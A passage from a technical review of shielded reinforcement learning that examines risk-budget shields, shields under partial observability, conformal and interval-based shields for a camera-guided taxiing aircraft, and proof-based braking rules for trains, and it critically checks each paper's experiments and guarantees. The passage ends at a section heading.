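The shield has to remember how much of the risk budget remains, because the same action in the same state may be acceptable with one budget and not with another. It doesn't need a full record of the run. Allowing random choices can also increase the reward. If a shortcut has a risk of 0.1, the safe route has none and the limit is 0.05, the policy with the highest reward may be to take the shortcut half the time. A shield that could only allow or forbid the shortcut would lose that reward. In a finite environment with a known model, the best safe policy needs at most one such random choice, made at the start between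 two fixed policies. The limit then holds on average over runs, but a run in which the agent picks the shortcut has a risk of 0.1.

The proof that the shield is optimal compares it only with policies that are safe for every set of probabilities in the intervals. Until more data narrow the intervals, the agent cannot follow a policy that is safe in the real environment but unsafe in the worst case. The proof also requires exact values for the lowest possible risks. If the calculated values are up to 0.001 too high, the limit is 0.05 and the calculated minimum at the start is 0.03, the paper's formula guarantees only that the agent can behave like a given safe policy with a probability of at least 95% and take the safest course otherwise.

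The version used in the experiments is more restrictive. To keep learning simple, it raises every outcome's budget by the same amount above the minimum, as in the last row of the table, instead of letting the agent choose how to divide the budget. The drone gets 0.05 on each side, so it may take each shortcut at most half the time. It can't always take the left shortcut and never the right, although that policy is safe. The safety guarantee still holds, but the proof of optimality doesn't apply to this version.

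### Results with simulated data

The experiments used two versions of each of three tasks:

- Media Streaming, in which the agent keeps a buffer of data from running empty by choosing a slow or a fast connection. In one version it should use the fast one at most 50 times in 100 steps, and in the other it must keep a randomly changing danger level below a maximum.
- Color Bomb, a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, where one move in ten goes in a random direction. One version forbids bombs. The other permits them if the agent then reaches a medical station within 10 steps and stays there for another step.
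- Pac-Man, with one ghost in a 7 × 10 maze. In the second version, Pac-Man's own moves sometimes slip.

For each task, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields that used budgets. One used the true probabilities, and one used the observed frequencies as if they were exact. The other two used intervals, one with a known transition graph and the other with only a known minimum probability for each transition.

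Agents whose shields used single estimates often exceeded the risk limit, while those whose shields used intervals stayed within it wherever there were enough samples to build the shields. Both kinds of shield used the same budget rule and differed only in how they treated uncertainty, so the comparison isolates the effect of the intervals. Agents with interval shields earned less when samples were few, but with more samples their rewards approached those of the agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

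Several of the tests were lenient, with four of the six tasks allowing a failure probability of up to 0.5. The limit was 0.05 in the standard Pac-Man game and 0.01 in the version of Color Bomb with medical stations. The first streaming task hardly tests uncertainty, because its safety rule depends only on how often the agent chooses the fast connection. The 0.01 limit is the hardest to check with 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, since no failures in 45 episodes would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%.

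The larger problem is collecting the samples safely. The researchers drew them from a simulator, which can start in any state and try any action as often as needed. The Color Bomb grid has 225 cells and five actions, so the largest sample size, 20,000 for each combination, requires 22.5 million moves, many of them right next to a bomb. In a real environment, collecting these samples would cause the accidents that the shield is supposed to prevent. The guarantee doesn't cover this stage because it applies only to the agent's training once the shield exists. A simulator avoids the danger only if its probabilities match those of the real environment.

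## Hidden states and a map of what can happen

Most of the shields described so far need transition probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022; published at AAAI 2023) presents a shield that needs only a map of which transitions are possible, as the original 2017 shield does. It also works when the agent can't see its full state, such as when a robot doesn't know exactly where it is or where its pursuer has gone. Carr, Junges and colleagues have since extended the method.

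### Beliefs and sets of possible states

The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of observations and a function O(z | s) that gives the probability of observing z in state s. The agent receives only the observation, and several states may produce the same one.

If all the probabilities are known, the agent can keep a belief b, where b(s) is the probability that the current state is s. After action a and observation z, the new belief in each state s′ is proportional to

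O(z | s′) × the sum over all s of P(s′ | s, a) × b(s),

scaled so that the beliefs add up to 1.

Carr and colleagues don't assume these probabilities are known. Their program, which they call a state estimator, keeps only the belief's support, the set of states with a probability above zero. To update the set, it collects every state the action could lead to from any state in the set, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation.

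The safety specification requires that the agent have zero probability of reaching an unsafe state and that it eventually reach a goal with probability 1. A set of possible states is winning if a single plan, which may react to later observations, achieves both from every state in the set. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result from it is also winning.

### A robot that doesn't know its column

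Suppose a robot moves on this 3 × 3 grid. It starts in A1 or A2, but it doesn't know which.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | possible start | possible start | |
| B | | trap | |
| C | exit | | |

Each move takes the agent one or two cells in the chosen direction, and it stops at walls. It can observe only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or somewhere else. The shield evaluates the first move as follows.

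| Action | Result from A1 | Result from A2 | Possible states afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A1 | A2 | A1, A2 | allowed |
| East | A2 or A3 | A3 | A2, A3 | allowed |
| South | B1 or C1 | B2 or C2 | includes the trap | blocked |
| West | A1 | A1 | A1 | allowed |

Going south would be safe from A1, but the shield blocks it because the robot may be in A2. Going west moves the robot against the wall, so it must then be in A1. The shield then allows it to go south, which takes it either to the exit or to B1, where another move south reaches the exit. Going east first is a detour, but the shield permits it because two moves west would still bring the robot to A1.

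The shield doesn't choose the useful action, so an agent that kept going north would be safe but never finish. Carr and colleagues' guarantee that the agent reaches the goal therefore holds only if the agent keeps trying every allowed action in the situations it keeps returning to. Most learning agents do this because they choose partly at random, but the guarantee sets no limit on how long reaching the goal takes.

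### Why the map is enough

The shield would make the same decisions whether the probability that the robot is in A2 were 50% or 1%. The specification permits no risk, and a route to the trap has a positive probability whenever every step on it does. Whether the risk is exactly zero therefore depends only on which transitions exist. The same is true of reaching the goal. If each attempt has some fixed chance of success, the robot will eventually succeed, although at 1% it would take 100 attempts on average.

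*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, an earlier draft of the paper, argues that this is useful because designers often know which transitions are possible, even when they can at best roughly estimate the probabilities.

As with the water tank, an outcome missing from the model can cause an accident, here because the state estimator gets the robot's position wrong. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes stick, and the designers left this out of the map. The robot starts in A2, tries to go west and doesn't move. The estimator now lists A1 as the only possible state, so the shield allows the robot to go south. The robot is still in A2 and drives into the trap. The estimator can also rule out the true state if the designers overlook an observation that the state can produce.

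Extra transitions are again harmless for safety, but they can invalidate the guarantee of reaching the goal. If the map includes a door that never opens in reality, the shield may let the agent settle in a room with no other way out. The full guarantee therefore requires an exact map, while safety alone requires only that nothing is missing. (One sentence in the paper states the second condition the wrong way round, but the formal definition is correct.)

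### When no action is certain to be safe

If the designers add the sticking wheels to the map, the shield no longer lets the robot finish. Any move west might leave the robot in A2, so A2 stays on the list however many times it moves west. If the wheels stick 1% of the time and the robot was equally likely to start in either cell, three moves west reduce the probability of A2 to 0.5 × 0.01³, or one in two million. The shield still blocks the move south. No plan is certain to reach the exit safely, so the starting set is not winning and the method provides no shield for the full specification. If the specification only required the robot to avoid the trap, a shield would exist, but it would confine the robot to the top row forever.

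Carr and colleagues define no fallback for such cases. As with the original shield, an agent inside the winning region always has an allowed action if the map is correct. The shield's definition sets no requirements outside the region. The method also can't fall back on the safest action, because it has no probabilities to distinguish a one-in-two-million risk of a crash from a near-certain one. Designers would have to add risk estimates or a separate backup controller.

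Scarbro and Mangal (2026) found in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that this strictness may make the method too conservative to use with sensors that make occasional errors.

### Computing the shield for six tasks

The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states, so a program can't usually check them one by one. Carr and colleagues use a method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020). A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical conditions, first looks for a simple policy that reaches the goal safely from some set of states. The method records that set as winning, adds it as another goal, and searches for a policy that reaches either kind of goal. It repeats this until the solver finds nothing new. Every subset of a winning set is also winning, because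 the same policy works when there are fewer possible states, so the program needs to store only the largest winning sets.

This method may miss some winning sets, in which case the shield blocks more than necessary, but it never includes a set that isn't winning. All six test tasks take place on small grids.

| Task | What the agent can't fully see | States | Possible sets | Winning sets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
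| Obstacle: leave a maze with traps | its own position | 37 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 4.1 × 10^7 |
| Refuel: cross a grid without running out of energy | its position and battery level | 270 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^11 |
| Rocks: collect a valuable rock | which rocks are dangerous | 331 | 3.5 × 10^5 | 3.5 × 10^5 |
| Evade: reach a door before a faster robot catches it | the robot, when out of range | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.0 × 10^8 |
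| Intercept: catch a robot before it leaves | the robot, when out of range | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10^10 | 9.2 × 10^4 |
| Avoid: get past patrolling robots | the patrols' positions | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^15 |

Each shield took less than three minutes to compute. In Obstacle, under 4% of the sets are winning, and in Intercept, about one in 700,000 is. The experiments don't test what happens in the other sets, because a shielded agent never enters them.

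### Four kinds of agent

The researchers compared agents with no help, with only the state estimator, with only the shield, and with both. Agents with the estimator received the set of possible states as an extra input. The main learning algorithm was REINFORCE, which adjusts a neural network after each episode to make the actions from well-rewarded episodes more likely. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, most of them limited to 100 steps. Four other algorithms (DQN, DDQN, PPO and SAC) produced broadly similar results.

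Shielded agents never violated the specification. Unshielded agents violated it in an average of 3,153 of the 5,000 training episodes, or 63%. The paper gives no separate count for agents with only the estimator, but reports that they also made unsafe choices. Information about the past doesn't show an agent which actions are dangerous until it has tried them.

For example, one unshielded agent in Obstacle could have been in either of two columns. It estimated the value of going south at 784 and of going west at 733. Going south was a good move in one column, but the agent valued it at −456 in the other. It went south twice and hit a trap.

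The shield also helped agents learn, because rewards in these tasks are rare and an agent that crashes early never reaches them. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it reached the exit after about 47. In Avoid, the unshielded REINFORCE agent learned to stay in a safe corner for the whole episode. This earned −100, while the best possible score was 991.

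The paper shows the learning speed of the four agents mostly as curves. In Obstacle, the agent with only the shield needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn the task, while the agent with both the shield and the estimator learned it quickly. The shield generally contributed more than the estimator. In Obstacle, a shielded agent that received only the observation did better than an unshielded agent that also received the set of possible states and the list of actions the shield would allow. In the earlier draft, the researchers claimed that shielded agents needed an order of magnitude fewer training episodes, but in the later version they claim only that a shield may significantly speed up learning.

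The shield doesn't always increase the reward much. In Evade, it blocked moves that had only a very low probability of a collision, so unshielded agents rarely collided when they took them and scored almost as well. Agents moving at random reached the door only 8% of the time with the shield, compared with 1% without it. In Refuel, the shield could even reduce the reward when episodes were very short. With a limit of 13 steps, an unshielded agent often reached the goal by risking an empty battery, while the shielded agent turned back to recharge and ran out of time.

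### Removing the shield

A shield that blocks too much may be worth removing once the agent has learned the task, at least where an occasional violation is acceptable. Carr and colleagues tested this by training agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switching it off at once or applying it at each step with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Training continued in both cases. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks.

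| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

(The caption calls these figures violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one, so they must be totals.)

Switching the shield off all at once left agents only modestly safer than those that never had one. Their 1,867 violations all fell in the last 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47%. Agents that never had a shield violated the specification in at least 54% of the same episodes, a lower bound that assumes all of their first 1,000 episodes ended in violations. Phasing the shield out worked far better, probably because the agent met the consequences of unsafe actions one at a time while it still completed most episodes. A few violations continued, however, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes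 agents as remaining safe after shielded learning. The agents in the published learning curves also kept the state estimator, so they still depended on the map.

The Snake experiments by Könighofer and colleagues gave the opposite result when the shield was removed suddenly. In one experiment, an agent trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 games played without one, while an agent trained with a shield won only 698. When they played with a shield, both won just over 900. Snake is fully observable, and the unshielded agent could learn it well by itself. In the POMDP tasks, unshielded agents often failed to find the reward, so starting with a shield helped more. Könighofer and colleagues didn't test gradual removal.

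When violations are serious, it is simpler to leave the shield on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its safety filter, which corrects unsafe actions, but notes that this is harmless if the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind.

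### Larger maps

The shields above cover grids of modest size. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the same kind of winning region in a planner that simulates possible futures before each move. The planner stores only the region and checks actions as they come up, to avoid computing the allowed actions for every set in advance.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) instead divides the map into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a smaller shield for each. If the agent could be in more than one part, it may take only the actions that the shields for all those parts allow. On a 10 × 10 Obstacle grid, this cut the computation from 598 seconds to 55. On a 20 × 20 grid, computing the smaller shields took 1,605 seconds, while computing the single shield was unfinished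 after 100,000.

The researchers claim the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but the state counts they report show smaller gains. In Intercept, the largest model with a single shield had 9,690 states and the largest with divided shields had 49,235, about five times as many.

Agents with divided shields also had no violations, but they succeeded in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both reached 95%. The violation counts for unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, probably don't come from new runs, because they are identical to those in the earlier paper even though the new experiments cover four tasks instead of six.

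Dividing the shield can leave the agent stuck again, with no allowed action. If one quadrant's shield allows only east and another's allows only west, an agent that could be in either quadrant has no action that both shields allow. The simulated car that had to avoid another car and a pedestrian at once faced a similar problem. The safety proof for the divided shields shows that any action they all allow is safe, but not that such an action always exists.

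## An aircraft that misreads its camera

An aircraft that taxis by camera can't observe its state directly either. Its designers know how it responds to steering, but a neural network has to estimate its position from images and sometimes gets it wrong. If the network makes many kinds of mistakes, Carr and colleagues' shield blocks almost every action, because it ignores how likely each mistake is. Two later studies measure how often the network errs and use those error rates to build the shield. Neither study tests an agent that is still learning.

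### How often the network is wrong

Boeing is developing an experimental system that keeps a plane on the centreline of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the plane's distance and angle from the centreline. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues tested the network on 11,108 images. They counted a distance of more than 8 metres or an angle of more than 35 degrees as a failure. They divided the safe range into five positions (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and three angles (straight, left and right).

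The network's estimates were off by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average, and such errors are often large enough to put the plane in the wrong category. The network chose the correct position in 62% of the images and the correct angle in 70%. It chose the correct position 84% of the time when the plane was at the centre, but only 25% of the time when the plane was at the far left. In 38% of those far-left images, it put the plane at the centre. It recognized a plane angled to the left 96% of the time, but one angled to the right only 52% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the network does best when the plane is at the centre because its training images came mainly from there, and that the camera's position may explain the difference between left and right angles.

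### A set instead of a single estimate

Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction to turn the network's single estimate into a set of possible states. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard procedure. The network gives each category a probability, but these probabilities may be badly off. Engineers therefore take n calibration images, which they didn't use for training and whose true categories they know. For each image, they compute

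score = 1 − the probability the network gave to the true category.

They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they accept. If this score is q, the set for a new image contains every category that the network gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 images and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.8 and the network gives a new image probabilities of 0.6 for centre, 0.3 for left and 0.1 for far left, the set contains centre and left. The set misses the true category only if that category's score is above q. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the set misses the true category at most 10% of the time. This guarantee holds however bad the network is, but a bad network produces large sets.

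The guarantee also holds only on average over all images. In Boeing's data, 3.6% of the images showed a plane at the far left. A method that includes the true position 95% of the time could therefore miss it in all of those images.

Scarbro and colleagues first compute an ordinary shield with a fixed threshold θ, assuming the plane's state is always known. The conformal shield then allows an action only if the ordinary shield allows it in every state in the set. This requires no model of what taxiways look like or of how the network processes images.

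### How a larger set leaves fewer actions

In Scarbro and colleagues' model, the plane moves forward at every step and can steer left, steer right or go straight. It carries out the chosen action with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. If it is angled to one side and steers further that way, it exceeds the safe angle. If it is at the far left and angled left, going straight takes it off the taxiway.

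The table shows the risk of each action over one step. The last column lists the actions that remain at θ = 0.1 if the set contains that row's state and all the states above it.

| Possible state | Steer left | Go straight | Steer right | Actions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three |
| Centre, angled left | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | straight, right |
| Centre, angled right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | straight |
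| Far left, angled left | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | none |

Each of these states has at least one allowed action. The plane gets stuck only because the states need different corrections and it can't determine which one it is in. Falling back on the safest action doesn't help much. If the shield ranks actions by their highest risk in the table, steering right is the safest choice, but its risk is 0.90 if the plane is already angled right.

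Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield with a simulated wheeled robot, a TurtleBot4, in place of the plane. They trained a new network on 60% of 5,500 camera images and used 825 others for calibration. They then used a model checker to calculate what would happen over up to 30 steps if the plane always took the worst allowed action, a random one or the safest one. They suggest that the shield could also protect an agent during learning, but no agent learned anything in their tests.

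The conformal shield generally led to fewer failures than an ordinary shield that relied on the network's single estimate. But at confidence levels of 99% and 99.5%, the plane was very likely to get stuck, and it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield. Getting stuck accounted for part of the reduction in failures, since a run that ends early can't fail later. At 95%, the plane got stuck less often and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. The plane never got stuck with the ordinary shield, because each state, taken on its own, had an allowed action.

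### Stopping or handing over

Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous operation in a stuck state, treating such a state as an early warning, and estimating before deployment how often the system will reach one. Other possible responses are to take another camera reading, go straight or alert an operator. The study doesn't model any of these, and the plane in the model has no action for stopping. A run ends when the plane gets stuck, so the results don't show whether stopping there would be safe.

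Păsăreanu and colleagues had already modelled repeated readings. Their system checks each image for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. A more elaborate version could slow the plane down or notify an operator. About 82% of the images passed, so if successive checks were independent, the probability of ten failures in a row would be about 3 in 100 million. But images taken moments apart may show the same glare or shadow, so the true probability is probably much higher.

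Repeated readings also cause a problem for the conformal shield. If the plane keeps taking pictures until the set is small enough to allow an action, the guarantee doesn't cover the images selected this way. Păsăreanu and colleagues deal with the equivalent problem by measuring the network's accuracy separately on the images that pass their check.

Robotaxis have had problems with both stopping and handing over. In December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Cars operated by Waymo treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the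 middle of an intersection, forcing others to swerve around them.

Waymo's cars don't necessarily use a shield, but a shielded fleet could have the same problem. Fog that strands one vehicle may also strand all the others nearby, so a team of operators large enough for the average number of requests could be far too small when many vehicles need help at once.

### How the controller changes the images

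Conformal prediction requires the new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues collected their calibration images by putting the robot at random places on the taxiway, but the robot doesn't visit places at random when a controller is steering it.

Suppose the set includes the true state in 99% of images from near the centre and 59% of images from near the edges. If 10% of the calibration images come from near the edges, the average is 95%. If a controller then spends half its time near the edges, the average falls to 79%, even though the network and the sets haven't changed.

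The engineers could collect new calibration images while the shield is running, but recalibrating with them would change the sets, and therefore the actions the shield allows and the plane's path. Scarbro and colleagues propose repeating the cycle of calibrating and collecting images, but leave to future work whether this would give the guarantee they want. Even that guarantee would cover only one action at a time, and it would assume that the plane perceives its state perfectly after that action.

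*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem for a car and a pedestrian. Recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car don't show what they would do if the car accelerated. The method recalibrates after each change of plan and adds a margin for how much the next change could affect the pedestrian. In the paper's example, the car at first assumes that the pedestrian stays within 2 metres of a predicted path. If recordings then support a limit of 1.2 metres, and the new plan could shift the pedestrian by at most 0.3 metres, the car has to allow for 1.5 metres. This gives a guarantee in every round, but the designers need a safe limit to start with and a bound on how strongly the pedestrian reacts.

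*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar margin, while *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration data to account for the agent's influence. Repeating the calibration may not be enough on its own. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an existing method of repeated calibration is proven to converge under certain conditions, but not to produce reliable sets after each update.

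### Counting the misreadings in each state

The aircraft problem has a simpler solution. The controller affects how often the plane is at the far left, but not how often the network misreads the plane's position when it is there. Scarbro and Mangal therefore estimate a separate probability for each combination of true state and reading, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each.

In Boeing's data, the network classified 744 of the 1,972 planes that were angled right as straight. The 95% interval for this error rate is about 36% to 40%. The network classified none of the 2,101 planes that were angled left as angled right, but the upper bound for that error rate is 0.18%, so the shield still treats the error as possible.

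The TaxiNet model has 16 states, including one for failure, and 16 readings, so it needs 256 intervals. For all of them to be correct with at least 95% probability, the union bound limits each interval's error probability to about 0.0002, which makes the intervals wider.

As with the drone's slip rates, the intervals no longer hold if conditions change too much, for example in fog. The model also assumes that, for a given state, the error in one image doesn't depend on the errors in earlier ones. A shadow that misleads the network for several seconds breaks this assumption.

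### From one belief to a set of beliefs

The shield summarizes the readings and actions so far as beliefs. If the error rates were known exactly, the shield would have one belief and would update it with the formula from the previous section. Because the error rates are known only as intervals, many beliefs are consistent with the same history.

Scarbro and Mangal give a small numerical example, which fits a plane that is either at the centre or at the right edge and doesn't move sideways. Before the next image, the probability that it is at the centre lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then reads "centre". It gives this reading 70% to 90% of the time when the plane is at the centre and 20% to 40% of the time when it is at the edge. The new probability of the centre is lowest if the old one was 0.4 and the reading was as uninformative as the intervals permit:

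0.4 × 0.7 ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538.

In the opposite case, it is 0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871. The new range is therefore 0.538 to 0.871.

The shield allows an action only if it is safe with probability at least β under every belief in the set. An action that is safe only at the centre has a worst-case probability of being safe of 0.538, so the shield blocks it if β = 0.6. After a second "centre" reading, the worst case rises to 0.671 and the shield allows the action. If β = 0.9, the shield allows it only after five such readings in a row. The conformal shield can't combine readings in this way because it uses only the current image.

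With more states, the exact set of beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to store, so the program keeps only the lowest and highest probability of each state. It finds these bounds at every step by linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. The update isn't linear because it multiplies uncertain quantities, so the program replaces each product with linear limits that are certain to contain it.

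The resulting set includes every belief that the intervals permit and some that they don't. The shield may therefore block more actions than necessary, but it never allows one because the set is missing a possible belief. On TaxiNet, this simplification lowered the worst-case safety probability of an action by at most about 0.05 on average.

### What the guarantee is worth

The theorem guarantees that if the intervals contain the true error rates, the plane stays safe for a whole run of H steps with a probability of at least (βγ)^H. Here γ, which was 1 in all the experiments, is the lowest probability that an action remains safe for one step when the shield knows the true state. The theorem assumes that the plane always has an allowed action, so it doesn't cover a fallback used when no action is allowed.

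The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows, like the whole-run bound for a fixed threshold. With β = 0.95, the plane is guaranteed only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, though 66% of such runs avoided failure in the tests. With β = 0.85, the guaranteed chance falls to 4%. Guaranteeing 95% over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.997, which would probably leave the plane stuck much more often.

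### Results on four tasks

The tests used a controller that Scarbro and Mangal had trained by reinforcement learning without a shield. It no longer learned during the tests. If the shield blocked its choice, the program took a random allowed action instead. The four tasks were:

- TaxiNet, with the error rates from Boeing's network and runs of 20 steps
- Obstacle, a grid with 50 states but only three different readings
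- CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, with 82 states and 82 readings
- Refuel, a grid with 344 states and 29 readings, in which the agent can't directly observe whether it has crashed or run out of fuel.

The researchers compared five shields. One uses only the current reading. Another, Carr and colleagues' shield, tracks the possible states without their probabilities. A third keeps a single belief based on single estimates of the error rates. The fourth is the shield with a guarantee, and the fifth tracks a sample of up to 500 beliefs instead of bounding them all.

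Each cell gives the percentage of runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck. The rest finished safely. For each shield with a threshold β, the table uses the setting with the fewest failures. The true error rates varied at random within the intervals from run to run.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
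| Carr and colleagues | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too large |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| All beliefs, with guarantee | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too large | too large |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |

The first two shields prevented most failures on TaxiNet and Obstacle by blocking nearly every run. Carr and colleagues' method found no set of states from which the plane was certain to stay safe on the taxiway. In CartPole, a single reading is almost enough to identify the state, so all the shields that could run did equally well.

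The guaranteed shield had fewer failures than the single-belief shield on both tasks where it could run, but it got stuck more often. On Obstacle, getting stuck accounts for much of the difference. Among the runs that didn't get stuck, 28% failed with the guaranteed shield and 34% with the single-belief shield. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the system can stop safely. The comparison has no results for the controller without a shield, so it doesn't show how many failures either shield prevented.

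When Scarbro and Mangal searched the intervals for error rates that caused many failures, the guaranteed shield failed in 27% of TaxiNet runs, compared with 37.5% for the single belief and 34.5% for the sampled beliefs. In further TaxiNet tests with intervals of different widths, the guaranteed shield's advantage nearly disappeared. At its best setting with β = 0.9, it failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, while the single-belief shield failed in 29.5% and got stuck in 0.5%. With 200 runs for each figure, the 2.5-percentage-point difference in failure rates could easily be due to chance.

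The ranking also changes if the aim is to complete as many runs as possible. On TaxiNet, the single-belief shield then completed 63% of runs and the guaranteed shield 53%. On Refuel, the shield that used only the current reading completed 97%, with 3% failures and no stuck runs, while the single-belief shield completed 62%. β was only 0.5 at this setting, so the current-reading shield probably interfered very little with a controller that already did well.

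### The cost of the guarantee

The guaranteed shield was practical only for the two smallest models. On TaxiNet, it took 83 milliseconds per decision, while the single belief took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. The linear programs took too long to solve at every step for CartPole, which has 82 states, and Refuel, which has 344. Even these models are small, since dividing the taxiway more finely could by itself produce hundreds of states.

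Sampling beliefs is faster and worked on all four tasks, taking 21 milliseconds per decision on TaxiNet and 384 on Refuel. But a sample can miss the belief under which an action is most dangerous, so this version has no guarantee. It also was not always more useful, since its safest setting left every run on Refuel stuck.

### Comparing the two methods

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal one, using the error rates of the network trained on the simulated robot's images. At 99.5% confidence, the conformal shield failed least often, in 12.5% of runs, but got stuck in 85.5%. The guaranteed shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The single-belief shield failed in 47% and got stuck in 15%, and it completed the most runs.

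At 95% confidence, the conformal shield never got stuck, but 75% of its runs failed. The confidence level applies to each image, and a run has 20 steps. If errors were independent, all 20 prediction sets would contain the true state in 36% of runs at 95% confidence and 90% of runs at 99.5%. The test assumed that the images kept the same distribution as the calibration data, so it left out the distribution shift that the controller's own choices cause, which is a problem for conformal prediction.

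## Trains with uncertain physics: proved rules and braking

The designers of the taxiing aircraft knew how it would respond to steering but not exactly where it was. A train's position is easy to measure, but how hard it can brake may be uncertain, because that depends on the slope of the track and the condition of the brakes. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent write the train's physics as equations with unknown parameters and prove one control rule safe for all parameter values within given bounds. Measurements then narrow the bounds while the train runs, so the same rule allows more actions.

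### The distance a train needs to stop

The train must stop before a point e on the track. If it brakes at a constant rate b from speed v, it stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers

(v/2) × (v/b) = v²/(2b).

A train at position x and speed v can therefore stop in time if x + v²/(2b) ≤ e, provided it is certain to brake at rate b or harder. In the simplest adaptive version, Feng and colleagues assume that the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration the controller commands and θ and φ are unknown constants (this θ is unrelated to the risk threshold). θ could represent the effect of worn brakes, and φ a steady downhill pull. If B is the strongest braking command, the guaranteed braking rate b is the lowest possible θ times B, minus the highest possible φ.

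The controller makes a decision every T seconds. It may accelerate only if the train could do so for T seconds and still stop in time. With a as the strongest acceleration that could result, this takes a distance of

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The table applies both formulas to a train travelling at 30 metres per second. Its controller can command acceleration or braking of up to 4 m/s² and decides once a second. For simplicity, θ is 1.

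| Highest possible downhill pull | Guaranteed braking rate | Stopping distance | Distance needed to accelerate for one more second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 450 m | 718 m |
| 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 150 m | 237 m |
| 0 | 4 m/s² | 113 m | 177 m |

Measurements that lower the bound on the pull from 3 to 1 m/s² let the train accelerate for almost 500 metres longer. If the pull could be 4 m/s² or more, the brakes might not slow the train at all, so the rule could not rely on any stopping distance.

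### One proof for all parameter values

The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks every step and finds many of them automatically. The proof shows that the train never passes e, however many times the controller picks an allowed action and the train then moves for up to T seconds.

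The usual way to prove this is with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every allowed action preserves. Here it is x + v²/(2b) ≤ e. It implies safety, because v²/(2b) is never negative. While the train moves, the left-hand side changes at a rate of

v + v × v′/b = v × (1 + v′/b),

where v′ is the actual acceleration. If the train brakes at rate b or harder, v′ is at most −b, so the rate is zero or negative and the left-hand side can't grow. For acceleration, the distance test above makes sure that the invariant still holds at the next decision.

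Because the proof treats b as a symbol, the result holds for every positive b that the brakes can achieve. The theorem prover runs once, before the train operates, and the shield then only has to put the current numbers into the formula. The designers also have to prove that tighter bounds never make the invariant harder to satisfy. Otherwise a new measurement could turn a safe state into one that the proof doesn't cover.

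The four case studies in the paper required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X completed 27 automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user can prove the others in under an hour. During training, the shield took less than 15% of the computing time.

### Why braking must always be allowed

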